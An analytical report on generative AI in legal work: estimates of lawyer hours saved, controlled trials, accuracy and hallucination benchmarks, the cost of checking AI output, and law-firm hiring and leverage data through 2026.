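### What lawyers in large firms billed for

None of these forecasts took account of how much time lawyers spent on document review in the first place. Dana Remus, a law professor, and Frank Levy, an economist, found data on that. Remus and Levy (2017), in *Can Robots Be Lawyers?*, used invoices collected by Sky Analytics, a company that checks law firms' bills for corporate clients. Markoff himself wrote about the study in the Times, according to HughPickens.com, in *Will Advanced AI Spell the End of Lawyers?*

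The invoices ran from 2012 to early 2015, and those from 2014 totaled $2.31 billion. Each entry had one of 114 standard task codes, which Remus and Levy grouped into thirteen kinds of work. They also knew whether each lawyer was a partner and how long each associate had been in practice. The table gives their results for firms with more than a thousand lawyers, along with the share of time they assumed software would save on each task.

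| Task | Assumed saving | Associates, first two years | Other associates | Partners | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | 85% | 8.5% | 4.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Legal analysis and strategy | 19% | 23.5% | 28.7% | 31.1% | 28.5% |
| Document drafting | 19% | 4.4% | 5.4% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| Case administration | 19% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 6.0% | 3.7% |
| Due diligence | 19% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
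| Legal research | 19% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Court appearances and preparation | 5% | 12.0% | 14.7% | 13.8% | 13.9% |
| Legal writing | 5% | 10.1% | 12.5% | 9.5% | 11.4% |
| Advising clients | 5% | 8.3% | 6.2% | 14.8% | 9.3% |
| Fact investigation | 5% | 13.9% | 9.2% | 6.7% | 9.2% |
| Other communications | 5% | 9.0% | 11.1% | 5.1% | 8.8% |
| Negotiation | 5% | 2.4% | 2.3% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
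| Document management | 5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

*Share of billed hours. Associates in their first two years billed 18% of all hours, other associates 50% and partners 32%.*

Document review took up 4.1% of the hours, and 3.6% in smaller firms. Even the newest associates spent only 8.5% of their billed time on it, or about 157 hours in a year of 1,850. Twelve such associates would together do about one full-time job's worth of document review.

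Remus and Levy doubted that software had already removed most document review work, because few lawyers used predictive coding before 2012 and document review was only 6% of hours at the largest firms that year. They thought it more likely that clients had already moved the work to contract lawyers and cheaper countries. They also put due diligence (checking a company's contracts and records before a deal) in a separate category, and lawyers who don't handle lawsuits do no discovery.

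Research made up even less of the bill, at 0.5% overall and 1.6% for the newest associates. These figures are probably too low. Clients dislike paying for research, so the partner who prepares the bill may move those hours to "legal analysis and strategy" or leave them off.

### Rebuilding the 13% estimate

Remus and Levy had no measurements of how much time software saved on most legal tasks, so they borrowed figures from other industries. The 85% time saving for document review is their own assumption, which they set high to avoid understating the effect.

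The 19% comes from a bank department that dealt with problem checks, such as forged checks and ones customers had asked the bank to stop. After the bank replaced paper checks with digital images and reorganized the work, the department needed 470 people instead of 650, a 28% drop. Remus and Levy attributed two thirds of that drop to the images, which gives the 19%.

The 5% comes from a study of electronic records in 42 medical practices. Practices whose use of the records was one standard deviation higher produced 5% more per clinician workday. Part of the gain came from doctors passing some services to their assistants, so the figure partly measures work that moved to cheaper staff. That makes it an unreliable guide to how many hours software would save a lawyer negotiating a contract.

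Adding up the table's categories gives

0.85 × 4.1% + 0.19 × 39.7% + 0.05 × 56.0% ≈ 3.5% + 7.5% + 2.8% = 13.8%

Remus and Levy applied their savings to 2014 hours alone and reported a 13% reduction. They spread it over five years, or about 2.5% a year, because law firms adopt technology slowly. That is fast compared with the rest of the American economy, where output per hour had been rising by slightly less than 1.5% a year.

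The same savings can be applied to each group of lawyers.

| | From document review | From tasks at 19% | From tasks at 5% | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associates, first two years | 7.2% | 6.6% | 2.8% | 17% |
| Other associates | 3.8% | 7.3% | 2.8% | 14% |
| Partners | 0.9% | 8.5% | 2.7% | 12% |

The newest associates lose the largest share of their hours, as Markoff's readers would have expected, but the gap is modest. Partners save less time than associates on document review and more on analysis and administration. For every 100 hours the firm used to bill, associates would now bill about 58 instead of 68, and partners about 28 instead of 32. (Partners here include any who own no share of the firm.) On these assumptions, software that reduces hours by 13% would hardly change the ratio of associates' hours to partners' hours, which would fall from 2.13 to 2.06.

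Most of the estimate has little to do with electronic discovery. Legal analysis and strategy contributes 5.4 percentage points, compared with 3.5 from document review. The estimate would drop to about 10% if software saved only 5% of analysis time, and rise to almost 23% if it saved half. Nobody had measured that saving, so the estimate depends heavily on a guess. Remus and Levy expected computers to help least with a group of tasks that includes legal writing, which took 11.4% of hours.

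### What the estimate leaves out

Remus and Levy assumed that clients would buy the same amount of legal work as before, which is a demand elasticity of zero in Bessen's formula. With an elasticity of 0.5 and prices that fell in step with costs, a saving of 13% per task would reduce total hours by only about 7%. Remus and Levy cited industry surveys and government statistics to argue that constant volume was realistic at the time, but acknowledged that demand would change as firms adopted the tools.

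They also assumed that lawyers would use the software to do the same work faster instead of doing it better. A lawyer who saves an hour finding cases may spend it reading more of them, which leaves the client's bill unchanged. They treated the savings as entirely new, although firms had used some of the tools for years. Both assumptions make the estimate of lost hours too high.

When a partner bills research as legal analysis, the estimate doesn't change, because both have the same assumed saving. Unbilled hours are a bigger problem. Firms don't bill all the time of their newest lawyers, and if the missing hours went mostly into research or reading documents, the 17% for juniors is too low. The data also can't show a trend, because Sky Analytics had different clients each year.

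Solo practitioners, about 40% of practicing lawyers, do not appear in the data. Some of their income comes from simple wills, divorces and contracts, which people can now prepare with templates from companies such as LegalZoom. LegalZoom told Remus and Levy that most of its customers would never have hired a lawyer. The company had an interest in saying so, and nobody knew how many customers it took from small firms. If the number was large, the 13% estimate is too low for that part of the profession.

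Contract lawyers are missing too, though they did much of the reading that classification software was designed to replace. Remus and Levy relied instead on interviews with people in the industry and with company lawyers in charge of discovery. The interviewees said that predictive coding had replaced contract lawyers in some parts of document review, but that the number of documents had grown enough to keep overall employment steady.

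## What generative AI does in legal work, 2023 to 2026

Remus and Levy had no measurements of how much time software saves on most legal tasks. Since 2023, researchers have timed law students on the same assignments with and without generative AI. In the first of these trials, the students saved 19% of their time overall, which happens to be the figure Remus and Levy had assumed for drafting and analysis. The models have improved greatly since then, but it is less clear how much time they save once a lawyer's checking is counted.

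### From a list of cases to a written answer

Lexis and Westlaw returned a list of opinions for the lawyer to read, while a generative research tool returns an answer with citations. Practicing lawyers wrote the questions for Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, and one of the sample questions shows this difference.

A Virginia trucking company picks out two refrigerated trailers from a manufacturer. A finance company buys them and leases them to the trucking company for 60 months at $2,200 a month each. Four months after delivery both compressors fail, and the manufacturer goes bankrupt before honoring its warranty. The lease contains no warranty from the finance company and calls the payments "absolute and unconditional". Can the trucking company stop paying, and is the finance company responsible for the trailers?

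A lawyer using full-text search has to guess which words the judges used, as the searchers in the BART case did. Searching for "trailer", "lease" and "warranty" would bring back many irrelevant cases. Eventually she would learn that the law calls this arrangement a finance lease and the payment term a "hell or high water" clause. Searching for those terms would lead her to the right section of Virginia's commercial code. She would then read the section and the cases that apply it, and check that those cases were still good law.

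The model in an AI tool turns the lawyer's question into searches and can add legal terms that the lawyer didn't use. A program runs the searches on a database of cases or on the web and passes the useful passages to the model, which drafts an answer from them and cites a source for each point. A well-designed tool then checks the citations against the sources and searches again if something is missing. Engineers call this process retrieval-augmented generation. In Vals AI's test, the models averaged 26 web searches and 11 case-law searches per question.

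Some tools write the answer and its citations together, while others write first and look for sources afterward. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) describes a tool that finds and verifies supporting quotes before writing. The paper cites earlier research in which finding the evidence first led to fewer unsupported claims than writing the answer and citations together.

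Vals AI prints one model's full answer to the trailer question. The model's answer is no on both counts because, under Virginia law, the company's promise to pay became independent of the trailers' condition once it accepted them. The answer quotes the statute and an Iowa decision from 2011.

A lawyer still has to check whether the quoted section says what the answer claims, whether it is current, and whether a Virginia court would follow an Iowa one. The answer also states that the client operated the trailers for about four months, and uses this as evidence that the client accepted them. The question states only that the compressors failed four months after delivery. The client probably did operate the trailers for that long, but a lawyer would ask the client before relying on it, because $264,000 in payments over the life of the lease is at stake.

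### Time saved in controlled trials

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment in the summer of 2023 with 59 students from the University of Minnesota Law School. After watching about two hours of training videos, each student did four assignments typical of junior lawyers, two with GPT-4 and two without. The researchers paid the students a flat fee so that nobody gained by working slowly, and graded the assignments without knowing which had been done with GPT-4.

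| Assignment | Minutes without GPT-4 | Minutes with GPT-4 | Time saved | Change in grade (4-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint for a federal lawsuit | 161 | 122 | 24% | +0.17 |
| House-painting contract | 70 | 48 | 32% | +0.24 |
| Section of an employee handbook | 37 | 29 | 21% | +0.07 |
| Memo to a client | 244 | 216 | 12% | −0.07 |
| All four | 512 | 415 | 19% | |

GPT-4 saved students a statistically significant amount of time on every task, but it clearly improved quality only on the contract. On the two tasks where it improved quality most, weaker students gained more than stronger ones. Fast and slow students saved roughly the same amount of time.

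The percentage of time saved was smallest on the longest task, the memo, which required students to read four cases and give advice. Only the handbook section required them to find the law themselves, so the trial provides little evidence about research. The students also recorded their own times, and 22 of the original participants dropped out and were replaced, which could have skewed the sample toward people who enjoyed the work.

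Daniel Schwarcz, one of the three researchers, then led a larger trial with newer tools. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), 127 students from Minnesota and Michigan did six assignments with OpenAI's o1-preview, which works through a problem in steps before answering, with Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources, or with no AI. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) reports the results from the paper's first version. On five of the six tasks, o1-preview cut the time by 12% to 28% and Vincent AI by 14% to 37%. Unlike GPT-4, the new tools also clearly improved the quality of the work on four tasks, by 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent AI. The gains were mostly in clarity, organization and professionalism. Evidence that either tool made the work more accurate was mixed, and neither improved the one transactional task, a non-disclosure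 agreement.

The published paper reports productivity gains of 50% to 130%, more than the time savings can explain, since finishing a task in 37% less time raises output per hour by 59%. The productivity figures presumably also count better work as more output. Bessen's formula needs output per hour, so the time savings are the safer input. They give an A between about 1.14 and 1.59 on the tasks where the tools helped.

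The July 2026 trial by Worledge and colleagues comes closest to measuring checking. When a defendant doesn't respond to a debt collection suit, the lender can ask for a default judgment. Attorneys at the Los Angeles Superior Court have about four minutes per case to confirm that the paperwork meets more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers found that 4% of 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment had defects that should have prevented any judgment.

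Researchers built an assistant that makes a recommendation on each requirement and highlights the supporting passage in the file, then tested it with 66 law students. On average, students with the assistant were 25.9% faster and 6.0% more accurate per requirement than students without it. The gains were largest where students had to search through long documents, with time savings of up to 34%. The 25.9% figure already accounts for the time students spent reading the AI's advice and deciding whether to accept it.

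The evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (2026) cites a field study in which legal aid staff had access to generative AI for a month. Ninety percent of them reported that they were more productive, but no one reports having timed their work.

In the American Arbitration Association podcast interview *Can AI Make Lawyers Better*, Schwarcz discussed newer research in which stronger writers sometimes did worse after revising with AI. Fatigue, time pressure and too much deference to the tool may all contribute.

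### How often the answers are right

Early tools had serious accuracy problems. LexisNexis launched its first generative research tool in October 2023 and advertised its linked citations as "hallucination-free," meaning that the model had not made them up. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested it the next year, along with tools from Thomson Reuters, and found false or unsupported statements in 17% to 33% of answers. Experienced public defenders in New Jersey put 100 queries to NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies. According to *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), 66% of the answers had problems, even though the defenders had given the tool relevant briefs.

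Later tests compared AI with lawyers. The company Vals AI ran the first in February 2025, using assignments from large law firms and a comparison group of lawyers from the legal services company Cognia. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) lists Harvey, Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, Vecflow and vLex among the products tested. The February test did not cover legal research, which Vals AI tested separately that summer.

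Vals AI's report *VLAIR* compared four AI products with a group of lawyers on 200 legal research questions. The lawyers could use any tool except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing where they came from. Accuracy counted for 50% of the grade, the quality of the sources for 40% and presentation for 10%. The AI products averaged between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers averaged 69%. ChatGPT was about as accurate as the three specialist products but scored 6 points lower on sources.

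The lawyers were better on four of the ten question types, especially those that required context or combining the laws of several jurisdictions. They tended to give shorter answers and lost points when the reference answer had many parts. The results may not represent the market, because vendors could withdraw before publication. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that vLex did so, and that neither Thomson Reuters nor LexisNexis, the two companies that sell most American lawyers their research tools, took part.

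Testers have since become stricter. In *Legal Research Bench*, an answer passes only if it includes every element that the lawyers who wrote the question considered essential. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, earned 91% of the available points but passed only 55% of the questions. Every model did worse on questions that required it to reconcile conflicting authorities. On average, the models passed 21% of these questions, compared with 28% of all questions.

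Harvey, a legal AI company, wrote the hardest test, which uses whole assignments, such as a report on which of a company's contracts a buyer could lose in a takeover. In Harvey's *Legal Agent Benchmark Initial Results*, published in May 2026, the best model met every criterion on 7.1% of tasks. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, from November, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did so on 27.1%. Some of the increase may come from changes to the test, since Harvey removed 17 criteria that no model could have met and Vals AI fixed problems in the software that runs the models.

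Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the individual criteria. If a task has n criteria and the model meets each with probability q, independently of the others, it meets them all with probability

q^n

For q = 0.963 and n = 35, this is about 27%. At q = 0.98 it would be 49%. In reality failures tend to cluster and tasks vary in length, but the formula shows why scores on this test can rise quickly and why a low score doesn't mean the drafts are mostly wrong.

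A model can also meet every criterion and still invent something. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, current in December 2026, gives no credit for a task if the response contains a material hallucination, one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. The best performer is Astra for Law, a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 for legal research that launched in September (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research*).

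| Model | Criteria met | Tasks passed in full | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 20.8% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 95.1% | 10.0% | 0.89 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 96.0% | 8.9% | 1.68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 7.2% | 0.75 |

*Each model at its highest setting.*

Muse Spark met the most criteria but also hallucinated the most, so a lawyer who judged it by how complete its drafts looked would have trusted the wrong model. Astra for Law produced one material hallucination in about 33 tasks. That is far lower than the early tools' error rates, though the tests differ too much for an exact comparison. The early figures from Stanford and New Jersey, and Harvey's 7.1%, describe tools that newer models have overtaken. The 2025 comparison with lawyers is also out of date, but nobody has published a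 newer one on the same scale.

AI models grade the 2026 tests, which is another reason for caution. Both versions of Harvey's test also supply all the documents and measure how well a model works with files, so a high score wouldn't prove that a model can find the law.

### Invented and misread authorities

The New Jersey public defenders encountered hallucinations, incomplete answers and answers that missed the legal context. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI tools, points out that a mistake early in a long task carries forward, so the final document can be coherent but still rest on that mistake.

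An invented case is the most embarrassing of these errors and the easiest to catch, because a lawyer who looks up the citation finds either nothing or a case about something else. Discovering that a real case doesn't support the point takes more work, since she has to read it. Omissions are even harder to catch. Lawyers using full-text search couldn't see the relevant cases it had missed, and a confidently worded summary may give them even less reason to look.

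Lawyers have nevertheless cited many invented cases in court filings. Vals AI wrote in its October 2025 research report that more than 370 filings with false citations or wrong legal analysis from AI had been reported worldwide. Even a large firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, apologized to a bankruptcy judge for documents full of errors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026). An unsigned newsletter, AI Briefing's *The Hallucination Reckoning*, reports that a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $15,000 each for fake citations and that a San Diego lawyer faced a penalty of $110,000.

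Those penalties are small next to a large firm's revenue, but a lawyer's duty to check predates them. In 2023, for instance, California's bar told lawyers that they must review, validate and correct whatever generative AI produces.

### What checking takes back

Suppose a model answers a research question with ten citations. Vals AI reports that the lawyers' reference answers cited about six sources on average and that most models cited more. If confirming that a source exists takes one minute and reading the relevant part takes ten, checking all ten sources takes 110 minutes. At $600 an hour, that is $1,100 of an associate's time, while Claude Opus 5 cost about $7 per question. Checking only that the sources exist would be cheaper, but it would miss any that the model misread.

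Length adds to the work. The reference answers averaged 536 words, and every model wrote far more, up to about 2,300.

No published trial seems to have timed the checking of AI output separately. The students in Choi and colleagues' experiment presumably checked some of their own work, since they were trained not to rely on GPT-4 mechanically, but nobody measured the time a supervising lawyer would spend checking the result. Partners also check drafts that associates write without AI, so only the extra checking time should be subtracted from the time AI saves.

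Students drafted the complaint 39 minutes faster with GPT-4. If a partner bills $1,200 an hour and a student's work is worth $600, each extra minute of the partner's time cancels two minutes saved by the student. Just under 20 extra minutes of the partner's time would wipe out the gain on the complaint, and just under 15 would wipe out the 29 minutes saved on the client memo.

When a model does the whole assignment, checking matters even more. Let c be the time a lawyer needs to check the draft, as a share of the time she would have taken to do the job herself. Let p be the chance that the draft is right in every respect, and r the time needed to repair one that isn't. The share of time saved is

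1 − c − (1 − p) × r

With invented but plausible values of 30% for c and 20% for r, the best model of May 2026 (p = 7%) would save 51% of the time and the best of November (p = 27%) would save 55%. Quadrupling the pass rate adds so little because the lawyer doesn't know which drafts are right and has to check them all. Halving the checking time, with p still at 27%, would raise the saving to 70%.

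Tools that make checking faster may be more useful to lawyers than tools that make slightly fewer mistakes. Worledge and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints with different kinds of help. Highlighting the important passages cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone saved no time. Highlights take readers straight to the source, whereas readers who don't trust a summary have to go back to the source anyway.

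Lawyers could also check less as the tools improve. Choi and colleagues cite an experiment with recruiters by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who argued that better AI gives people less reason to stay attentive. If Astra for Law makes a material error in one task out of 33, a lawyer who checks carefully will usually find nothing and may stop checking before an error appears. The measured time saving would then grow, but clients would bear the risk of missed errors.

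### Faster adoption than Lexis or predictive coding

Forty law firms with at least 500 lawyers gave Bloomberg Law details of their technology, and all of them said they used legal AI tools in 2025, about two years after the first such products went on sale. The share was only slightly lower in 2024.

The earlier tools spread more slowly than generative AI, although the dates of their adoption are less precise. Three years after Lexis opened, only one state attorney general's office was using it, and services priced for solo lawyers were still new in 2000. Lawyers hardly used predictive coding before a judge approved it in 2012, but they could ask a chatbot for a first draft without anyone's permission.

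Lexis subscribers needed a special terminal and training, whereas generative AI runs on computers that lawyers already have. Lawyers also want it. Dan Surowiec, chief information officer at Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, told Bloomberg Law he had "never experienced this kind of pull for new technology". He said the firm's vetting and training, not its lawyers, were slowing adoption. Jeff Cody, managing partner of Norton Rose Fulbright, said most of the firm's clients expected lawyers to use AI.

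The figure of 40 out of 40 overstates how much lawyers use AI in their daily work. Firms reported on themselves and chose which questions to answer, and a firm counts as a user whether ten of its lawyers use the tools or all of them do. Lawyers were still less likely to use AI than older software such as electronic billing. Large firms said that, on average, 78% of their lawyers had completed AI training, and Norton Rose said 80% of its lawyers had adopted legal AI tools.

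The order of adoption may also be different this time. Larger firms were the first to use Lexis, but Zhang and colleagues found that firms with lower revenue per lawyer report stronger AI integration, so the tools may be helping cheaper firms catch up with the most expensive ones. However, these firms can still be large, and their AI integration is self-reported.

Cheaper firms can use generative AI partly because of its price. In 1976 an hour on Lexis could cost about twice as much as an hour of a lawyer's time. On Harvey's test, Gemini 4 Argon took 29 minutes and cost $10.55 per assignment, about the price of one minute of an associate's time at $600 an hour.

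The price is also falling quickly. In Artificial Analysis's version of the test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, passed 8.6% of tasks at $13.67 each. GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November, passed 11.1% at $1.92 each, 86% less. In Vals AI's version, Meta's Muse Ember passed 25% of tasks at 12 cents each.

These savings are trivial for a single assignment, because the lawyer's checking time costs so much more than the model, but they matter for work in bulk. At 12 cents a task, a company could run a model over 10,000 contracts for $1,200. Having a lawyer spend ten minutes checking each result at $600 an hour would cost $1 million.

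## Legal hiring, leverage and work volume, 2023 to 2026

Associates at large firms are billing more hours for each hour a partner bills, and the firms' total hours, rates and profits have also risen. If lawyers there were saving as much time as the students in the trials did, associates' hours should have fallen relative to partners' by now. Graduate hiring is flat or falling, depending on who counts it, but firms probably made most of the decisions behind the latest figures before their lawyers had generative AI tools.

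### Associates' hours and partners' hours

Thomson Reuters publishes a quarterly index of hours, rates and expenses at 195 large and midsized American law firms, according to Karen Sloan of Reuters. The company also sells legal AI, and its customers would probably like to hear that firms can adopt AI without losing lawyers. The figures come from the firms' own finances, so the company's commercial interest is more likely to affect how it explains them than the figures themselves.

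Miranda, an analyst at the company, reports that associates worked 1.55 hours for every hour equity partners worked in the last quarter of 2025, the highest ratio on record. The previous peak was 1.44 in the last quarter of 2008, and the average over the following decade was 1.26. The ratio was 1.47 in each of the first two quarters of 2026. It is usually lower early in the year, so it could set another record by December.

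Non-equity partners worked 0.91 hours for each equity partner hour in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 0.50 during the financial crisis. Miranda calls this ratio unprecedented. Thomson Reuters' *Q2 2026 LFFI* (2026), a summary of the same index, calls it the highest since late 2018. The two descriptions are consistent only if the summary's comparison goes back no further than late 2018.

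These figures are hard to reconcile with the forecast that AI would eliminate junior jobs at law firms. Miranda finds that demand leverage rose by about 0.07 a year in what she calls the AI era, whereas software that removes associates' hours should lower it, if only slightly on Remus and Levy's assumptions.

Most of the latest rise in the ratio of associate to equity partner hours comes from associates working more. In the second quarter of 2026, associates' hours were more than 4% higher than a year earlier, while equity partners' hours fell. If associates' hours rose 4% and partners' hours fell 1%, a ratio of 1.40 would become 1.47, which matches the trend. About four fifths of the increase would come from the associates.

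Miranda contrasts this with 2008, when, she argues, layoffs left fewer associates with more work each. That explanation is incomplete because demand leverage counts all associates' hours together, and layoffs do not raise that total. Equity partners' hours must have been falling faster than associates' hours. The peak also came at the end of 2008, before most of the layoffs, which came in 2009.

Associates and non-equity partners together worked 1.94 hours for each equity partner hour at the late 2008 peak, and 2.38 at the peak in the second quarter of 2026. Non-equity partners account for 0.41 of that 0.44 increase, and associates for only 0.03.

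Demand leverage can also rise when a firm changes people's titles. Suppose 100 equity partners each bill 1,500 hours, and associates bill 1.47 times as much in total. If the firm moves five of the partners to non-equity status and everyone's hours stay the same, the ratio rises from 1.47, the 2026 figure, to 1.55, the record. Such changes may be common, because the non-equity tier is growing quickly. SurePoint's *Law School Hiring Report* (2026) finds that in 2025 non-equity partners became a majority, 50.9%, of partners at the 200 American firms with the highest revenue. But retitling can't explain why associates' own hours grew by 4%.

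Two other limits matter more for the forecast about juniors. "Associate" covers everyone from first-year graduates to lawyers with eight or nine years' experience, so the ratio could rise while firms used fewer beginners and more senior associates. Hours alone also can't show whether AI played a part. Miranda leaves open whether firms have become more efficient, partly through AI, or have only become dependent on associates and non-equity partners whom they might struggle to keep.

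### Graduates and experienced hires

SurePoint, a legal technology company that sells data on lawyers' moves, counts how many graduates and how many experienced associates (lateral hires) join the 200 highest-revenue firms each year.

| Year | New graduates | Lateral associates | Graduates' share of associate hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9,247 | 10,400 | 47% |
| 2022 | 7,489 | 8,941 | 46% |
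| 2023 | 7,640 | 6,476 | 54% |
| 2024 | 7,417 | 7,000 | 51% |
| 2025 | 7,426 | 7,852 | 49% |

Lateral hires overtook graduate hires in 2025, but they had also outnumbered them in 2021 and 2022, when few people had heard of generative AI. The comparison is also limited because SurePoint counts an associate's move between two of the 200 firms as a lateral hire, even though the move doesn't change the total number of associates the firms employ.

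The flat number of graduates is more informative because the firms were growing. Thomson Reuters' figures imply that firms have recently added lawyers at about 3% a year. At that rate, a graduate class that stays the same size for three years shrinks by about 8% relative to the firm. Artificial Lawyer's *New Associate Hiring is Flat* (2026) suggests that AI now plays some part in this but points out that the trend began before firms used it widely. It also cites two older trends, clients' reluctance to pay for beginners and the growth of companies' legal departments, and notes that firms can charge more for laterals and need to train them less.

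SurePoint's webinar slides, *Law School to Law Firm* (2026), state that AI "hasn't slowed entry-level hiring yet". The Global Legal Post's *Demand for AI experience drives lateral associate hiring increase, study finds*, which draws on two SurePoint reports, names AI as a major reason that firms prefer laterals. Both can be true, because AI can create work for experienced lawyers without doing the work of beginners. Clients want advice on what AI means for copyright, privacy and liability, so firms are hiring lawyers who already know the subject. Lateral hiring of associates who specialize in AI grew 106% in 2025.

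Other organizations count graduate hiring differently and get different results. The National Association for Law Placement (NALP) surveys where each year's graduates are working the following March, and Gray and Taylor's *Employment for the Class of 2025* (2026) reports the results. Firm Prospects, which tracks hiring at 4,000 firms, measures graduates' share of all associate hires. That share fell from 46% in 2024 to 38% in 2025, according to ABA Journal's *Firms are pivoting toward associates with more experience, new report says*. The Law Reporters' *US Law Firms Increasingly Favour Experienced Lateral Hires Over Fresh Graduates* (2026) adds that total associate hires fell 5%, to 24,441. The numbers in the last row are calculated from these figures.

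| Who counted | Whom they counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SurePoint | Graduates joining the 200 highest-revenue firms | 7,417 | 7,426 | 0% |
| Gray and Taylor | Graduates at firms with more than 500 lawyers | about 7,120 | 6,588 | −7.5% |
| Gray and Taylor | Graduates in private practice of any size | 20,810 | 19,869 | −4.5% |
| Firm Prospects | Graduates hired as associates by 4,000 firms | about 11,800 | about 9,300 | −22% |

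SurePoint's and NALP's figures may differ because of law clerks, graduates who spend a year or two working for a judge before they join a firm. NALP counts them as clerks in the year after graduation, and they made up 10% of the class of 2025's jobs. If SurePoint counts them as new graduates when they arrive at a firm, a rise in returning clerks could hide a fall in direct hires. NALP (2026) did find that firms hired 17% more lawyers who had gone straight from law school to a clerkship. The two sources also cover different groups of firms, one ranked by revenue and the other by size.

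The 22% fall is hard to believe. It would mean about 2,500 fewer graduates hired, yet NALP found a loss of only about 940 across all of private practice. NALP knew what 97% of the class was doing, so its total is more reliable. Firm Prospects may have missed some hires or recorded them in a different year.

SurePoint's claim that the 7,426 hires it reports were 17% of the year's graduates also looks wrong. It uses a class size of 42,723, up 8%, from the Law School Admission Council, but NALP counts 36,206 graduates, down 7%. James Leipold, an adviser to the Council, also describes a smaller class in *The Job Market for New Law Grads*. With NALP's total, the share would be about a fifth.

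### A strong job market for a smaller class

Of the class of 2025, 92.8% had jobs by March 2026, the second-highest rate NALP has recorded, after 93.4% the year before. A record 84.6% had jobs that required admission to the bar. But there were about 2,700 fewer jobs than for the class of 2024, and the employment rate barely moved because the class had shrunk nearly as much. If the class had stayed the same size, that number of jobs would have employed about 86% of it.

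AI is a poor explanation for much of the loss. The federal government froze hiring in January 2025 and withdrew offers, and the number of graduates it hired fell from nearly 1,100 to about 690. Public interest groups lost federal money and hired more than 475 fewer graduates. Law firms account for about a third of the lost jobs, and firms with over 500 lawyers account for more than half of that third. Hiring at those large firms fell for the first time since the class of 2014, but they still hired two thirds more graduates than the roughly 3,950 they hired from that class.

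Gray and Taylor ask whether this is a correction after several unusually good years or a lasting change that generative AI has partly caused. For the class of 2025, the timing of recruitment favors a correction. Large firms hire most of their graduates from summer programs held a year before graduation, and they make offers for those programs months earlier. The class of 2025 attended in the summer of 2024, so firms probably made most of the offers in the second half of 2023, when LexisNexis was just launching its first generative research tool. Few firms could have based those offers on time AI had already saved them, though some may have acted on what they expected it to do.

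Hiring for the next class was weaker. Leipold, in *NALP: Accelerating Recruiting Trends Amidst Market Slowdown*, reports that the median number of offers for summer programs was the lowest on record in the latest cycle. The average summer class in 2025 was the smallest since 2020, and at the largest firms the smallest since 2012. Those students graduated in 2026, and Gray and Taylor expect NALP's count of their jobs to show another fall at large firms.

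Leipold attributes the caution to economic uncertainty, including uncertainty about AI. Kate Reder Sheikh, a legal recruiter, similarly said in Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Bet on Both AI and Humans, for Now* (2026) that firms facing an unstable world are wary of an investment that takes three years to pay off.

Firms now recruit even earlier. They made 85% of their offers for summer 2026 before July 2025, when the students had just finished their first year, up from 34% a year before. A firm that decided in mid-2026 that AI could do a first-year associate's work would therefore hire fewer students for the summer of 2027. The effect would first appear in the figures for the class of 2028, which NALP would publish in 2029. Those figures will also be hard to interpret, because that class is the largest to enter in 13 years and its employment rate could fall even if firms hired as many people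 as before.

Job openings respond faster. Leopard Solutions' *Q1 2026 Legal Jobs Report* (2026), which uses SurePoint's data, reports 17.3% more new associate openings in early 2026 than a year earlier, and 24.5% more at the 200 highest-revenue firms. SurePoint's *Legal Hiring Remained Resilient Throughout Q2* reports that firms then became more cautious about posting new jobs. Most of these openings are probably for experienced lawyers, since firms recruit graduates through summer programs.

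### Total jobs and official projections

Legal services employed about 1.237 million Americans in April 2026, 20,800 (1.7%) more than a year earlier, according to FindLaw, citing Bureau of Labor Statistics data. FindLaw adds that many of the new jobs are for paralegals, legal secretaries and similar staff, whom forecasters usually expect software to replace first.

The number of licensed lawyers is a weaker indicator of AI's effects, because people keep their licenses for decades. LawFuel's *How Many Lawyers Are in the US?* (2026) lists 1,363,017 active lawyers in 2020, 1,355,963 in 2024 and 1,374,720 in 2025. Its 2024 figure is about 33,000 higher than the American Bar Association's survey figure, a gap larger than the rise from 2024 to 2025.

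The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected in August 2026 that employment in legal occupations would grow about as fast as the average for all occupations from 2025 to 2035. It expects about 82,600 openings a year, most of them to replace people who leave. In the previous round, the Bureau's *Lawyers* projected 35,900 additional lawyers over ten years, a 4% increase from 864,800 in 2024. The Bureau projected almost no growth for paralegals, with only 600 added to 376,200.

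These projections are weak evidence because the Bureau's forecasts for paralegals have already swung from strong growth to almost none. The drop is consistent with AI reducing demand for paralegals, but demand could have weakened for other reasons. The Bureau does not expect either occupation to collapse.

### Cuts that employers and vendors blame on AI

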